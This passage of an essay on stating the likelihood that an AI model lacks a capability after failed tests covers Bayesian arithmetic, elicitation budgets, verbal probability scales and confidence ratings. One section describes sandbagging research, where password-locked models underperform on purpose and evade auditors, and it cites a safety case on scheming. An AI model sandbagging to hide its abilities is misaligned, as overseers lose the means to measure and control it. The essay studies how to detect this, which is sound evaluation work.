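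Nearly all of the remaining doubt concerns elicitation. Suppose the tester reached the 70% detection probability by considering what would happen if some available setup worked. There might be a 60% chance that the tester's own setup also works at least half the time, a 15% chance that it works in one attempt out of ten, and a 25% chance that it never works. Ten attempts would almost always catch the first case and would catch the second about 65% of the time, for a total of about 70%. A thousand attempts would catch both, but the detection probability would rise only to 75%, and the likelihood would fall only from 11% to 10%.

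A different setup can help far more. Suppose the tester tries a second setup that also has a 70% detection probability. If its weaknesses are unrelated to those of the first, it will reveal the capability in 63 of the 90 models that the first test missed, leaving 27 capable models among 727 failures, or about 4%. But if it has the same weaknesses, for example because both setups lack the software that the paper relied on, it will miss nearly all of the same 90 models and the likelihood will stay near 11%. For two setups designed by the same team in the same week, the likelihood is probably between 4% and 11%.

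For simplicity, the calculation assumes that models without the capability always fail. A model whose best success rate is 40% lacks the capability as the claim defines it, but would probably succeed at least once in ten attempts if the tester found its best setup. If a tenth of the 700 models without the capability succeeded at least once, the likelihood after ten failures would be 90/720, or 12.5%.

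### Where the prior could come from

One source for the prior is the record of similar models. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes this approach, in which developers compare a new model's scores with those of models they have already assessed. If Model M scores no better on related tests than an older model that many people have tried and failed to use for this purpose, 30% is probably too high. But if testers elicited the older model badly too, their mistake carries over into the prior.

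Another source is a panel of forecasters, but they can be badly wrong. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what percentage of laboratory novices with access to AI models would complete three biology tasks in a trial. The median forecast was 27%, and the actual figure was about 5%. Virologists, who knew the work best, had a median of 40%, while people with strong forecasting records had a median of 16%. These groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but every group's median was at least three times the actual figure.

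Whatever the prior's source, the tester should write it down before running the test. Someone who sees ten failures and then chooses a "prior" of 10% has probably already counted the failures, and will count them again when applying Bayes' rule.

The table shows how much the answer depends on the two inputs. Each cell gives the likelihood that Model M has the capability after the test fails to reveal it.

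| Prior | Detection probability 40% | Detection probability 70% | Detection probability 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| 30% | 20% | 11% | 4% |
| 50% | 38% | 23% | 9% |

Reasonable testers could disagree about which cell to use, which is a serious objection to giving any figure. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Stephen Barrett and colleagues (2026) reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the stealth and the awareness of its own situation that it would need to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. They asked whether the test results were more likely if this was true than if it was false, which is the comparison that Bayes' rule requires. They considered calculating a figure but decided against it because they found the necessary numbers "highly subjective" and the pieces of evidence overlapped.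 They concluded that the results gave "weak confirmation" that the model lacked these abilities in actual use.

Their reasons are good, but the judgment is still subjective when the numbers are left out. A reader of "weak confirmation" can't tell how much doubt the reviewers started with, or whether it fell by a tenth or by half. With the table, people who disagree can at least see where they disagree.

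The disagreement may not matter to the decision, either. Kaur gives the standard rule that a developer should go without safeguards only if the odds that the model is dangerous are below 1/L, where L is how many times worse it is to leave safeguards out wrongly than to add them needlessly. If the manager thinks a missed capability would be a hundred times as bad as unnecessary safeguards, the likelihood must be below about 1%. Every likelihood in the table is higher than that, so the manager should add the safeguards whichever tester is right. If a missed capability would be only five times as bad, the cut-off is about 17%, and the decision depends on whether the detection probability is 40% or 70%.

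### How often tests miss what a model can do

The most direct way to estimate a detection probability is to run the same test on models known to have the capability. Kaur calls such a model a positive control. If the tester's setup got seven out of ten such models to reproduce a paper, 70% would be a reasonable estimate, though a sample of ten leaves a wide margin of error. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them. A capability that no model has yet shown may have no suitable control.

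Without a control, the tester has to rely on studies of how much better elicitation raises scores. Many of these studies vary the computing budget, measured in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded these as failures. AISI also suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. At a 5% success rate, a model would fail ten attempts in a row 60% of the time, but at 30% it would do so only 3% of the time.

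Even with the 50-million limit, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average, and none cost as much as $60. The claim about Model M allows $10,000 an attempt, so a tester who matched AISI's budget would leave almost all of the permitted spending untried.

The benefit varies greatly between tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI more tokens than published tests normally allow. The table shows the average gains on five sets of tasks.

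| Tasks | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench: work on a command line | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
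| HealthBench: medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

For the two largest gains, the spread was nearly as big as the gain. The gains on the programming tasks were small partly because the starting point was generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two sets by about 25%, but on HealthBench even a 600-fold increase hardly helped. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. Reproducing a paper involves a lot of code, so Model M's tester should expect extra computing to matter.

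A tight token budget lowers performance most on longer tasks. AISI estimated that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models have an 80% success rate on cybersecurity tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they reach the same rate on tasks that would take about 14 hours. In a separate study of simulated attacks on computer networks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

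A larger token budget doesn't always help a model that runs out of tokens. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its token limit in about 81% of its failures on a set of cybersecurity tasks, yet a much larger budget made almost no difference to its success rate. So if Model M was still working when its budget ran out, the tester can't assume that it would have succeeded with more tokens. A better check is to raise the budget in steps and see whether performance is still improving at the last step.

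Whether a model can try again also matters. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam. Scores rose 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right and 9 points when they did not. The claim about Model M requires the model to choose which answer to submit, so the 9-point gain is the relevant one. Even that may be too high, because the researchers counted a question as solved if any submitted answer was right.

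Better tools can have a larger effect than any of this. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks down a jump from 5% to 100% like the one in Meta's case. New tools took GPT-4 Turbo to 71% on a single attempt, and repeated attempts accounted for the rest. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, cites work by METR in which changes in elicitation made much more difference on some tasks than moving to the next version of a model.

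None of these studies gives a detection probability for Model M, because they measure changes in average scores, while the tester needs the chance that the setup caused a particular failure. They do suggest that 70% is hard to defend if the tester used only a typical budget and standard tools. About 40%, and therefore a likelihood of 20%, would be a better starting point. To justify 70%, the tester would need to have raised the budget until performance stopped improving, tried different tools, and preferably trained the model on similar tasks.

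### Models that fail on purpose

A model may also fail because it is hiding what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether people could detect this. One team trained five models, two of which performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and examined the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

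More encouragingly for Model M's tester, the same experiment showed that training a sandbagging model on a single correct example of the task restored its full performance every time. The training sometimes improved honest models too, so it was a poor way to detect sandbagging. But whether Model M has the capability matters much more to the manager than whether its earlier failures were deliberate.

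*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports similar success on multiple-choice reasoning with eleven password-locked models, using a method that adjusts a model's internal activity without retraining it. But in both studies, researchers had installed the sandbagging themselves. Taylor and colleagues warn that sandbagging may be harder to remove from a model that developed it for its own reasons. Even in their experiment, training on different tasks did not remove it. They also say that ten models and one team of investigators were too few to estimate a detection rate.

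The possibility of sandbagging matters most when the tester combines several tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Model M, if it has the capability, would recognise any test and fail it deliberately. This lowers the detection probability of the first setup from 70% to 63% and raises the likelihood from 11% to 14%. After a failed test with a second setup that could miss the capability for otherwise unrelated reasons, the likelihood is 7%, compared with 4% if sandbagging is ignored. Adding more setups cannot bring it below about 4%, because they would all miss the capability if Model M sandbagged. A positive control would not reveal this problem unless the control model also sandbagged.

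### Why "no significant difference" is not a likelihood

Researchers usually test whether AI helps people do something dangerous by comparing a group that has AI with a group that does not. They call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large. Readers can easily mistake "no significant difference" for a finding that the AI did not help.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling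 DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). The difference was not significant, but the interval includes both a large reduction in the success rate and a more than twofold increase. On cell culture alone, 68.8% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without it, a difference that narrowly missed significance.

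Because so few people had finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in the trial in a Bayesian model. For a typical task of this type, the model gave a ratio of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that AI help raises the success rate. For the three core tasks together, the probability was 77.8%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves some caution. Still, the trial supports a statement of likelihood, "AI probably helped a little", as well as the test result, "no significant difference".

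A trial's statistical power is a kind of detection probability, the chance that the trial would find a significant effect if an effect of a given size existed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, and 73% power to detect a tripling.

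By Bayes' rule, the words "not significant" alone can be weak evidence against an effect. Suppose a health official thinks it equally likely that AI doubles the odds and that it has no effect. A trial with 36% power would miss the doubling 64% of the time. If there were no effect, the result would be non-significant about 95% of the time, assuming the usual 5% rate of false alarms. A non-significant result therefore lowers the probability of a doubling only from 50% to 40%. The actual counts, which slightly favoured the internet group, are stronger evidence against a doubling, but an official who hears only "no significant difference" does not have them.

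Parry and colleagues' forecasters responded cautiously to the results. When 65 of them reconsidered the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The trial also has the elicitation problem. In an essay for METR (2026), one of the trial's authors notes that it measured the models' abilities together with the participants' skill in using them. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although photographs of an experiment might have helped the models diagnose problems. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that AI significantly helped novices with biology tasks on a computer, where poor manual skill could not affect the result. The models in the laboratory trial also date from the summer of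 2025, so even a precise estimate of their effect would be weak evidence about the much stronger models available now.

### Whether a test can set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on what a model can do, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation could be improved. A model might even learn a missing skill from material in its prompt. By October 2026, *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) described the idea that tests set only a lower bound on capability as a "commonplace".

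The calculation for Model M supports them if an upper bound means proof, because the likelihood after a failed test reaches zero only if the detection probability is 100%, and no tester can claim that. But a manager can act on a likelihood without proof, and the first failed test lowered the likelihood from 30% to 11%. A second failed test, with an independent setup, lowered it to 4%.

Barnett and Thiergart also make the stronger claim that evaluations "do not provide strong evidence about the lack of capabilities". Whether this is true depends on the detection probability. At 40%, a failed test multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 0.6, which is weak evidence. At 90%, it multiplies them by 0.1. A tester who has no idea of the detection probability can still say that the failures have not made the capability more likely, so the prior probability is still an upper bound.

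The claim also avoids part of Barnett and Thiergart's objection because it is limited to today's elicitation and a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI testing, likewise asks for "reliable upper bounds on AI agent performance within available budgets". Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception for misuse by people, where testers need only be better at eliciting a model's abilities than the attackers they are worried about. They doubt that current testers meet this standard, especially against governments. They make no exception for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester had found.

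Their argument is much stronger for rare events. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 attempts, and one such answer would be a disaster. Kaur calculates that 100,000 independent attempts would still produce no dangerous answer about 37% of the time, and recommends using other kinds of evidence when the rate may be this low. *What Lies Beyond Perception* adds that an evaluator can certify only the differences it can perceive. This would be a serious problem if the tester had to judge whether Model M's research ideas were original, because the tester might mistake a good idea for a bad one.

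Neither problem is severe for Model M, because the claim requires success in at least half of attempts and the tester can compare the results with the paper's own numbers. The tester can therefore still put the likelihood at 11% despite Barnett and Thiergart's argument. But the tester has to disclose the 70% detection probability behind that figure, because a manager who thinks 40% is more realistic should use a likelihood of 20% instead.

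## Choosing a scale, or choosing numbers

The tester puts the likelihood that Model M has the capability at 11%. A manager who thinks the test had only a 40% chance of revealing the capability would put it at 20%. Someone who shared that doubt and had also started from even odds would put it at 38%. The right word for each likelihood depends on the scale.

| Likelihood that Model M has the capability | American scale | British scale | IPCC scale |
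|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely | Unlikely |
| 20% | On the boundary between very unlikely and unlikely | At the top of highly unlikely, next to a gap | Unlikely |
| 40% | Unlikely | Realistic possibility | About as likely as not |

At 11%, the American and British terms mean nearly the same thing. The IPCC's term sounds weaker, but 11% is just above the 10% limit of its "very unlikely". Since Mastrandrea and colleagues treat that limit as fuzzy, an IPCC author could defend either term. At 40%, the three terms would give readers quite different impressions of the same judgement. A developer that could choose its scale and wanted to avoid safeguards would have an obvious reason to prefer the American one.

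The wording also depends on whether the tester states the claim as having the capability or lacking it. A 40% chance that Model M has the capability is a 60% chance that it doesn't. On the British scale, the tester could write that there is a "realistic possibility" that Model M can reproduce the paper, or that it is "likely" that it can't. But the American terms for 40% and 60% are opposites ("unlikely" and "likely"), and the IPCC's "about as likely as not" covers both.

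### Where one band ends and the next begins

The American bands touch, so every likelihood from 1 to 99% has a term, but a tiny change in the evidence can change the term. The 20% in the table is 20.5% before rounding, which makes it "unlikely". If the detection probability were 42% instead of 40%, the likelihood would be 19.9%, which is "very unlikely". No tester can estimate a detection probability that closely. ODNI also ends one band and starts the next at 20%, so a tester whose likelihood rounds to 20% can use either term.

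On the British scale, a tester whose estimate is 22% falls in the gap between "highly unlikely" and "unlikely" and has to decide which is closer to the evidence. That seems reasonable for a judgement that could easily be five points out. Five points matter more near the bottom of the scale, because the harm a manager should expect doubles between 5% and 10% but rises by only a quarter between 20% and 25%. When the tester ran a second setup and allowed for sandbagging, the likelihood was 7%, which falls in the gap between "remote chance" (up to about 5%) and "highly unlikely" (from about 10%).

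The IPCC's bands overlap, so each low term sets an upper limit. "Very unlikely" means at most 10%, and "unlikely" means at most 33%. This suits negative capability claims because a tester can often justify an upper limit better than a single figure. For two setups designed by the same team, for example, the likelihood was between 4% and 11%. That range spans two American terms, "almost no chance" and "very unlikely", but falls entirely within the IPCC's "unlikely".

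The drawback is that "unlikely" covers every probability up to 33%, so a tester who wanted never to be wrong could use it even for 0.5%. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to choose the most informative wording, but a reader can't tell whether a tester did so.

The most helpful design for the manager depends on the likelihood at which the decision changes. The cut-off for adding safeguards was about 1% if a missed capability would be a hundred times as bad as needless safeguards, and about 17% if it would be five times as bad. With the 1% cut-off, the American "very unlikely" is enough for the manager to decide, because its band starts at 5%, but the IPCC's "unlikely" isn't, because its band includes likelihoods below 1%. The 17% cut-off lies inside the bands of all three terms that describe 11%, so the manager would need the number.

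### Below 1 in 100

The American, IPCC and British scales don't distinguish a 1 in 100 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance. The American scale has no term for likelihoods under 1%. The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1%, and the British "remote chance" goes up to about 5%.

A calculation shows when this matters. Suppose that releasing a model without safeguards would cause $1 billion of harm if the model has some capability, and no harm if it doesn't. Safeguards would cost $2 million and prevent all of the harm.

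- At a likelihood of 1 in 100, the expected harm is $1 billion × 0.01 = $10 million, so the safeguards are worth buying.
- At 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is $1 billion × 0.00001 = $10,000, so they are not.

The break-even point is the cost of the safeguards divided by the harm, which here is 0.2%, or 1 in 500. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers likelihoods both above and below that. If the harm were only $20 million, the break-even point would be 10%, and the manager could safely skip the safeguards on hearing "exceptionally unlikely", without knowing how far below 1% the likelihood was.

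Failed tests alone will rarely justify likelihoods that low. If a tester starts with a 30% prior that the model has the capability, and each setup has a 70% chance of detecting it if it exists, the tester would need five failed setups with entirely unrelated weaknesses to get below 1 in 500, and nine to get below 1 in 100,000. With a 10% chance of sandbagging, the likelihood would stay above about 4% however many setups failed. A tester can justify a much smaller figure when the prior is already tiny, as it might be for a small, old model that thousands of people have used.

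Very low figures are more common in estimates of risk, because these multiply several probabilities. If there is an 11% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, a 1% chance that somebody tries to use it for an attack and a 1% chance that the attack then succeeds, the chance of all three is about 1 in 90,000. A developer who reports only that such an attack is "exceptionally unlikely" leaves out most of the information in that figure.

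Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to give figures for unlikely extremes where they can, because risk depends on consequences as well as probability. ODNI tells analysts to pay particular attention to alternative explanations and outcomes when an improbable event could have a large impact. Neither piece of official guidance provides words for different degrees of rarity.

*If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014), a history of attempts to put numbers on intelligence judgements, reproduces the box of definitions that the US National Intelligence Council began printing in its estimates after the Iraq failure. The box includes "we cannot rule out", which the Council used for an unlikely or remote event whose consequences were serious enough to mention. OpenAI used the same phrase about Astra. A reader who applied the Council's definition would have badly misread OpenAI's statement, because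 within weeks the company believed that Astra had reached its Critical threshold.

The bottom of the scale was also the main difficulty with a proposal that circulated among AI safety researchers in 2024 to adopt the IPCC's terms as the default in public writing. Part of the case for it was that many people who reject what climate scientists or AI researchers tell them are sincerely confused about what the researchers are claiming. The IPCC had also tested and refined its terms over many years of public controversy, and borrowing them would spare readers another set of definitions. But someone who uses "virtually certain" for 99 to 100% has no stronger term for 99.99%. The suggested remedy was to give numbers at the extremes, and the proposal accepted that numbers are often better elsewhere too. This seems right, because "about 1 in 10,000" needs no explanation, whereas readers would have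 to look up a phrase that a tester coined for it.

### How much accuracy the words lose

The UK agencies prefer words because they argue that percentages would look too precise. This assumes that the extra precision tells the reader little. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested that assumption on forecasts of world events.

Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts from 1,832 volunteers in tournaments that an American intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The volunteers gave percentages in answer to 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date. They replaced each percentage with the midpoint of its band. On the American scale, for example, anything between 45 and 55% became 50%.

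They measured the accuracy lost to rounding with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. If rounding raised a group's score on a question from 0.16 to 0.20, that was a 25% loss of accuracy. The table shows the average loss.

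| Forecasters | American scale (seven bands) | Seven equal bands | Three equal bands | Two equal bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters, the top 2% each year | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The three bands represent reports that give only low, moderate or high confidence, which readers often interpret as likelihoods. The two bands represent reports that say only "we assess" or "we judge". Both lose a lot of information, so a developer who writes only that it is "moderately confident" should at least move to a seven-term scale. Moving from the American scale to exact percentages gains much less. Across all forecasters, the loss from using that scale instead of percentages was 0.7%, which was statistically reliable but small.

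The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their errors were small to begin with. Someone who gives a 1% chance to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0001. Rounding the forecast to 3%, the midpoint of the lowest American band, multiplies the score by nine, but only to 0.0009. The superforecasters' median loss on the American scale was 1.7%, compared with the average of 6.1%.

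Rounding hurt superforecasters' scores most at the ends of the scale, and many negative capability claims belong at the low end. When forecasts were rounded into seven equal bands, superforecasters' scores became 86% worse on average in the lowest band, which runs from 0 to 14%, and only 2% worse near even odds. But for forecasters as a whole, rounding in the lowest band slightly improved the median score, probably because some had been overconfident and rounding raised a forecast of 1% to about 7%. A tester with a long record of accurate low estimates should therefore write "2%", but one with no record, which describes most testers, may do just as well with "almost no chance".

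Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many equal bands each forecaster could use before finer distinctions stopped adding detectable accuracy. The average superforecaster could use about eleven. Their regression implies between three and four for an average forecaster outside that group, although one person's forecasts may be too few to reveal a small loss of accuracy. Forecasters randomly assigned to an hour of training, or to a team, could use more bands than others. Education and skill with numbers made no detectable difference once the researchers allowed for accuracy, so Kent's poets may have no special reason to avoid numbers.

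This result may not apply to Model M. The volunteers always thought in percentages, so the study doesn't show what happens when people choose a word from the start. It covered only forecasts of future events, made on average 76 days before the question closed, whereas the claim about Model M concerns a present fact. Friedman and colleagues expect judgements about the present to support at least as much precision, but they had no data on this. Every tournament question had an answer that judges could record, but a tester may never find out whether some untried setup would have worked.

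Rounding would hardly change the tester's main figure of 11%, since the midpoint of the American "very unlikely" is 12.5%. Rounding would matter more at 20%, which is on the boundary between two categories and becomes 12.5% or 32.5% depending on which category the tester picks.

### Would fewer bands be better?

The former analyst who wrote in The Cipher Brief that colleagues rarely used the American scale blames its seven bands and proposes four. The analyst recalls debates about whether something was "likely" or "very likely" when "likely" would have been enough for the reader, and argues that nobody can judge human behaviour to within five percentage points. The analyst believes broader ranges would make analysts more willing to make a call and more often right.

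The regression result for ordinary forecasters gives this some support. But the complaint about five-point precision applies mainly to the ends of the American scale, since "unlikely" and "likely" are each 25 points wide. A broader band is "more often right" only in the sense that it more often contains the true likelihood. On the proposed scale, "unlikely" appears to cover everything below 30%, and "possible" runs from 30 to 50%. Model M would be "unlikely" to have the capability whether the probability was 1%, 11% or 20%. The scale is therefore too coarse for a manager whose cut-off is 17%, and even more so for one whose cut-off is 1%.

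The analyst's stronger point is that a scale has no benefits if analysts find it cumbersome and ignore it, and few people will consult a table of seven terms for a quick email or phone call. A tester who writes one carefully reviewed statement about Model M has more time. For that purpose, merging the lowest bands would lose distinctions that the manager needs, while merging "likely" with "very likely" would do little harm to a claim that the tester thinks is probably false.

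### The Defense Intelligence Agency's percentages

American military intelligence has tried expressing probabilities as numbers. Marchio traces the trial to complaints in the mid-1970s from senior Defense Department officials, especially Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary, who was tired of phrases such as "it is believed". The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) was a promising place to start. Its recent director, Daniel Graham, had worked under Kent, who later recalled that the agency had printed his chart inside the cover of its estimates. Samuel Wilson, who took over the agency in 1976, thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, intelligence analysts could be more precise too.

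In January 1976, DIA analysts began adding two ratings to judgements in selected reports. A percentage gave the probability that the judgement was right, and a letter from A to C gave the analyst's confidence in the source material. The agency then asked 750 readers for their opinions of the ratings. Most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages and said that these increased their confidence in the information, but few liked the letters. In July, the agency dropped the letters and extended the percentages to all major judgements in its Defense Intelligence Notices, one of its main series of reports.

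The favourable survey is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only 17% of readers replied and those who liked the experiment may have been more likely to answer. Respondents also said that numbers made them trust the reports more, which would be a benefit only if the numbers were accurate. A DIA analyst from the period told Marchio that the agency had not consistently tracked accuracy.

The practice lasted at least until August 1977 and probably about two years longer. Marchio found no definitive explanation for its end, but he thinks its sponsors' departure was among the main causes. Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later, and the White House committee that had pressed for change was already gone. An intelligence study in April 1977, based on interviews with 97 people who wrote or read the reports, found little demand for numerical scales. Some analysts lacked training,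 and others worried that a percentage would make a hunch look more precise to readers than it was. Foreign crises and congressional investigations also distracted everyone involved.

So the trial showed that percentages need a sponsor, training and somebody to track their accuracy, all of which an AI developer could provide. It did not show that percentages mislead readers or make judgements worse. Some American estimates still used numbers afterwards. A 1983 estimate of the Soviet space programme defined "very low" as less than 10%, and at least four national estimates between 1992 and 1994 gave odds or percentages for important judgements.

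### Separating evidence from ignorance

A more radical objection applies to both words and percentages. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability describes AI risks poorly because our ignorance about them is so much greater than their randomness. He illustrates the difference with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank.

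- The evidence that the next roll will be a star comes from one face in six, so the "belief" in a star is 1/6.
- Two faces are known to be blank and the other four could all have stars, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6.
- A person who has to give a probability might go by the three visible faces and say 1/3.

Belief measures the evidence for a statement, and plausibility is 1 minus the evidence against it. The gap between them is ignorance. Lohn writes this as a triplet: certainty that the statement is true, certainty that it is false, and ignorance. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

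The same probability can come from very different triplets. Lohn gives the example of a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe. An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] has weighed all the evidence and found that most of it points against a catastrophe. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] knows almost nothing, but has slightly more evidence against a catastrophe than for one. Both would answer "25%", and a verbal scale would give both the same word.

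This approach lets the tester leave out the prior, the most disputed number in the calculation for Model M. With a detection probability of 70%, the ten failures count for 0.7 as evidence against the capability and provide no evidence for it. The remaining 0.3 is ignorance, because the test could have missed the capability. The triplet is [0, 0.7, 0.3], so the belief that Model M has the capability is 0 and the plausibility is 30%. A second failed test with unrelated weaknesses would lower the plausibility to 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If the detection probability were 40%, the plausibility after one test would be 60%.

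A tester who does have a prior can include it as a triplet, so the prior of 30% becomes [0.3, 0.7, 0]. Multiplying the compatible parts of the two triplets gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for the capability and 0.7 against it. The remaining 0.21 is conflict between the prior's support for the capability and the test's evidence against it. Dempster's rule shares out the conflict in proportion and gives 0.09/0.79, the same 11% as Bayes' rule. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 9% and a plausibility of 30%.

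The two methods use the same evidence, so the tester would have to justify the choice between them as well as the detection probability. Lohn acknowledges that different methods can give varied and even paradoxical results, and that experts have had less practice with belief and plausibility than with probability. His formula for turning a triplet back into a probability does not use the third number. For the ten failures alone it gives 0%, which no tester should report. A manager who hears that it is "30% plausible" that Model M has the capability may also take this for a 30% likelihood, when 30% is only the upper limit on the likelihood given the test.

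Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. Model M's tester could answer both questions without new mathematics. Nothing in the test suggests that the model has the capability, and the evidence that it doesn't is ten failures with a single setup. A manager who knows this can see that the 11% could change a good deal after one more test.

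## Rating confidence in the evidence separately from likelihood

Model M's tester puts the likelihood at 11% but suspects that another week of testing could change that estimate a good deal. The manager can't tell this from the words "very unlikely". American and British intelligence agencies and the IPCC use a second rating, confidence, for this kind of doubt. But they disagree on what it measures, and the people who use it often struggle to distinguish it from likelihood.

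### What the rules require

ODNI lets American analysts base their confidence in a judgement on the logic and evidence behind it, including the quantity and quality of the source material, and on their own understanding of the topic. Its directive gives "high confidence" as an example of a confidence level, but doesn't define it or list any others. The directive also forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

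Under this rule, the tester can't write "We have low confidence that Model M is very unlikely to be able to reproduce the paper", which some readers would take to mean the model probably can reproduce it. Two sentences are clearer: "Model M is very unlikely to be able to reproduce the paper. We have low confidence in this judgement, because we tried only one setup."

The rule against combining a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence doesn't cover a sentence that gives only a confidence level. "We have high confidence that Model M cannot reproduce the paper" is allowed because it contains no likelihood term. A reader will probably take it to mean about 90 or 95%, though the tester hasn't committed to any figure. An editor could still object because the directive separately asks analysts to explain the likelihood behind major judgements.

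The UK government tells analysts more about how to arrive at a rating, which can be high, moderate or low. They use an evaluation tool with three categories:

- **Information base** concerns the information and sources behind the assessment.
- **Analytical rigour** concerns how the analysts examined that information.
- **Complexity and volatility** concerns the topic itself, for example how quickly a situation is changing.

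Analysts add a short statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from, what effect it has and, where appropriate, how they could increase their confidence. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA, 2025), who sets standards for British analysts, also asks them to identify "collection opportunities" that would alter their uncertainty. For Model M's tester, every untried setup is a collection opportunity. The published guidance doesn't explain how to combine the three categories into one rating, so two analysts could agree on all three and still give different ratings.

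The IPCC has the most elaborate system. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. Authors then rate the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these two ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence generally increases with more evidence and agreement, but the same pair of ratings can lead to different levels.

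The guidance also restricts when authors may add a likelihood:

| What the authors can establish | What they may report |
|---|---|
| Very little, because the processes are poorly known or hard to measure | The evidence and agreement ratings only |
| The direction of a change, or its order of magnitude | Confidence where possible, otherwise the evidence and agreement ratings |
| A range of values | A likelihood for the range where possible, otherwise confidence only |
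| A likelihood for an event or outcome | The likelihood, for which confidence should be high or very high |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution, for which confidence should be high or very high |

Ten failures with one setup are limited evidence. If the tester's confidence in the 11% isn't high, the fourth row excludes the figure, and the tester would have to report something like "limited evidence, medium agreement". This rule protects readers from numbers based on little evidence. It suits a panel that can return to the question in its next assessment, but a manager who must decide this week can't compare "limited evidence" with a cut-off of 17%. The manager would have to guess a likelihood, probably knowing less about the test than the tester does.

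IPCC authors don't always follow the fourth row. Their fifth assessment called it "very unlikely", with medium confidence, that the world would eventually warm by more than 6°C if carbon dioxide doubled. The guidance says elsewhere that authors needn't state their confidence in a probability if that confidence is high or very high, which implies that they may give a probability with lower confidence if they disclose it. This looser reading is better for claims about AI models.

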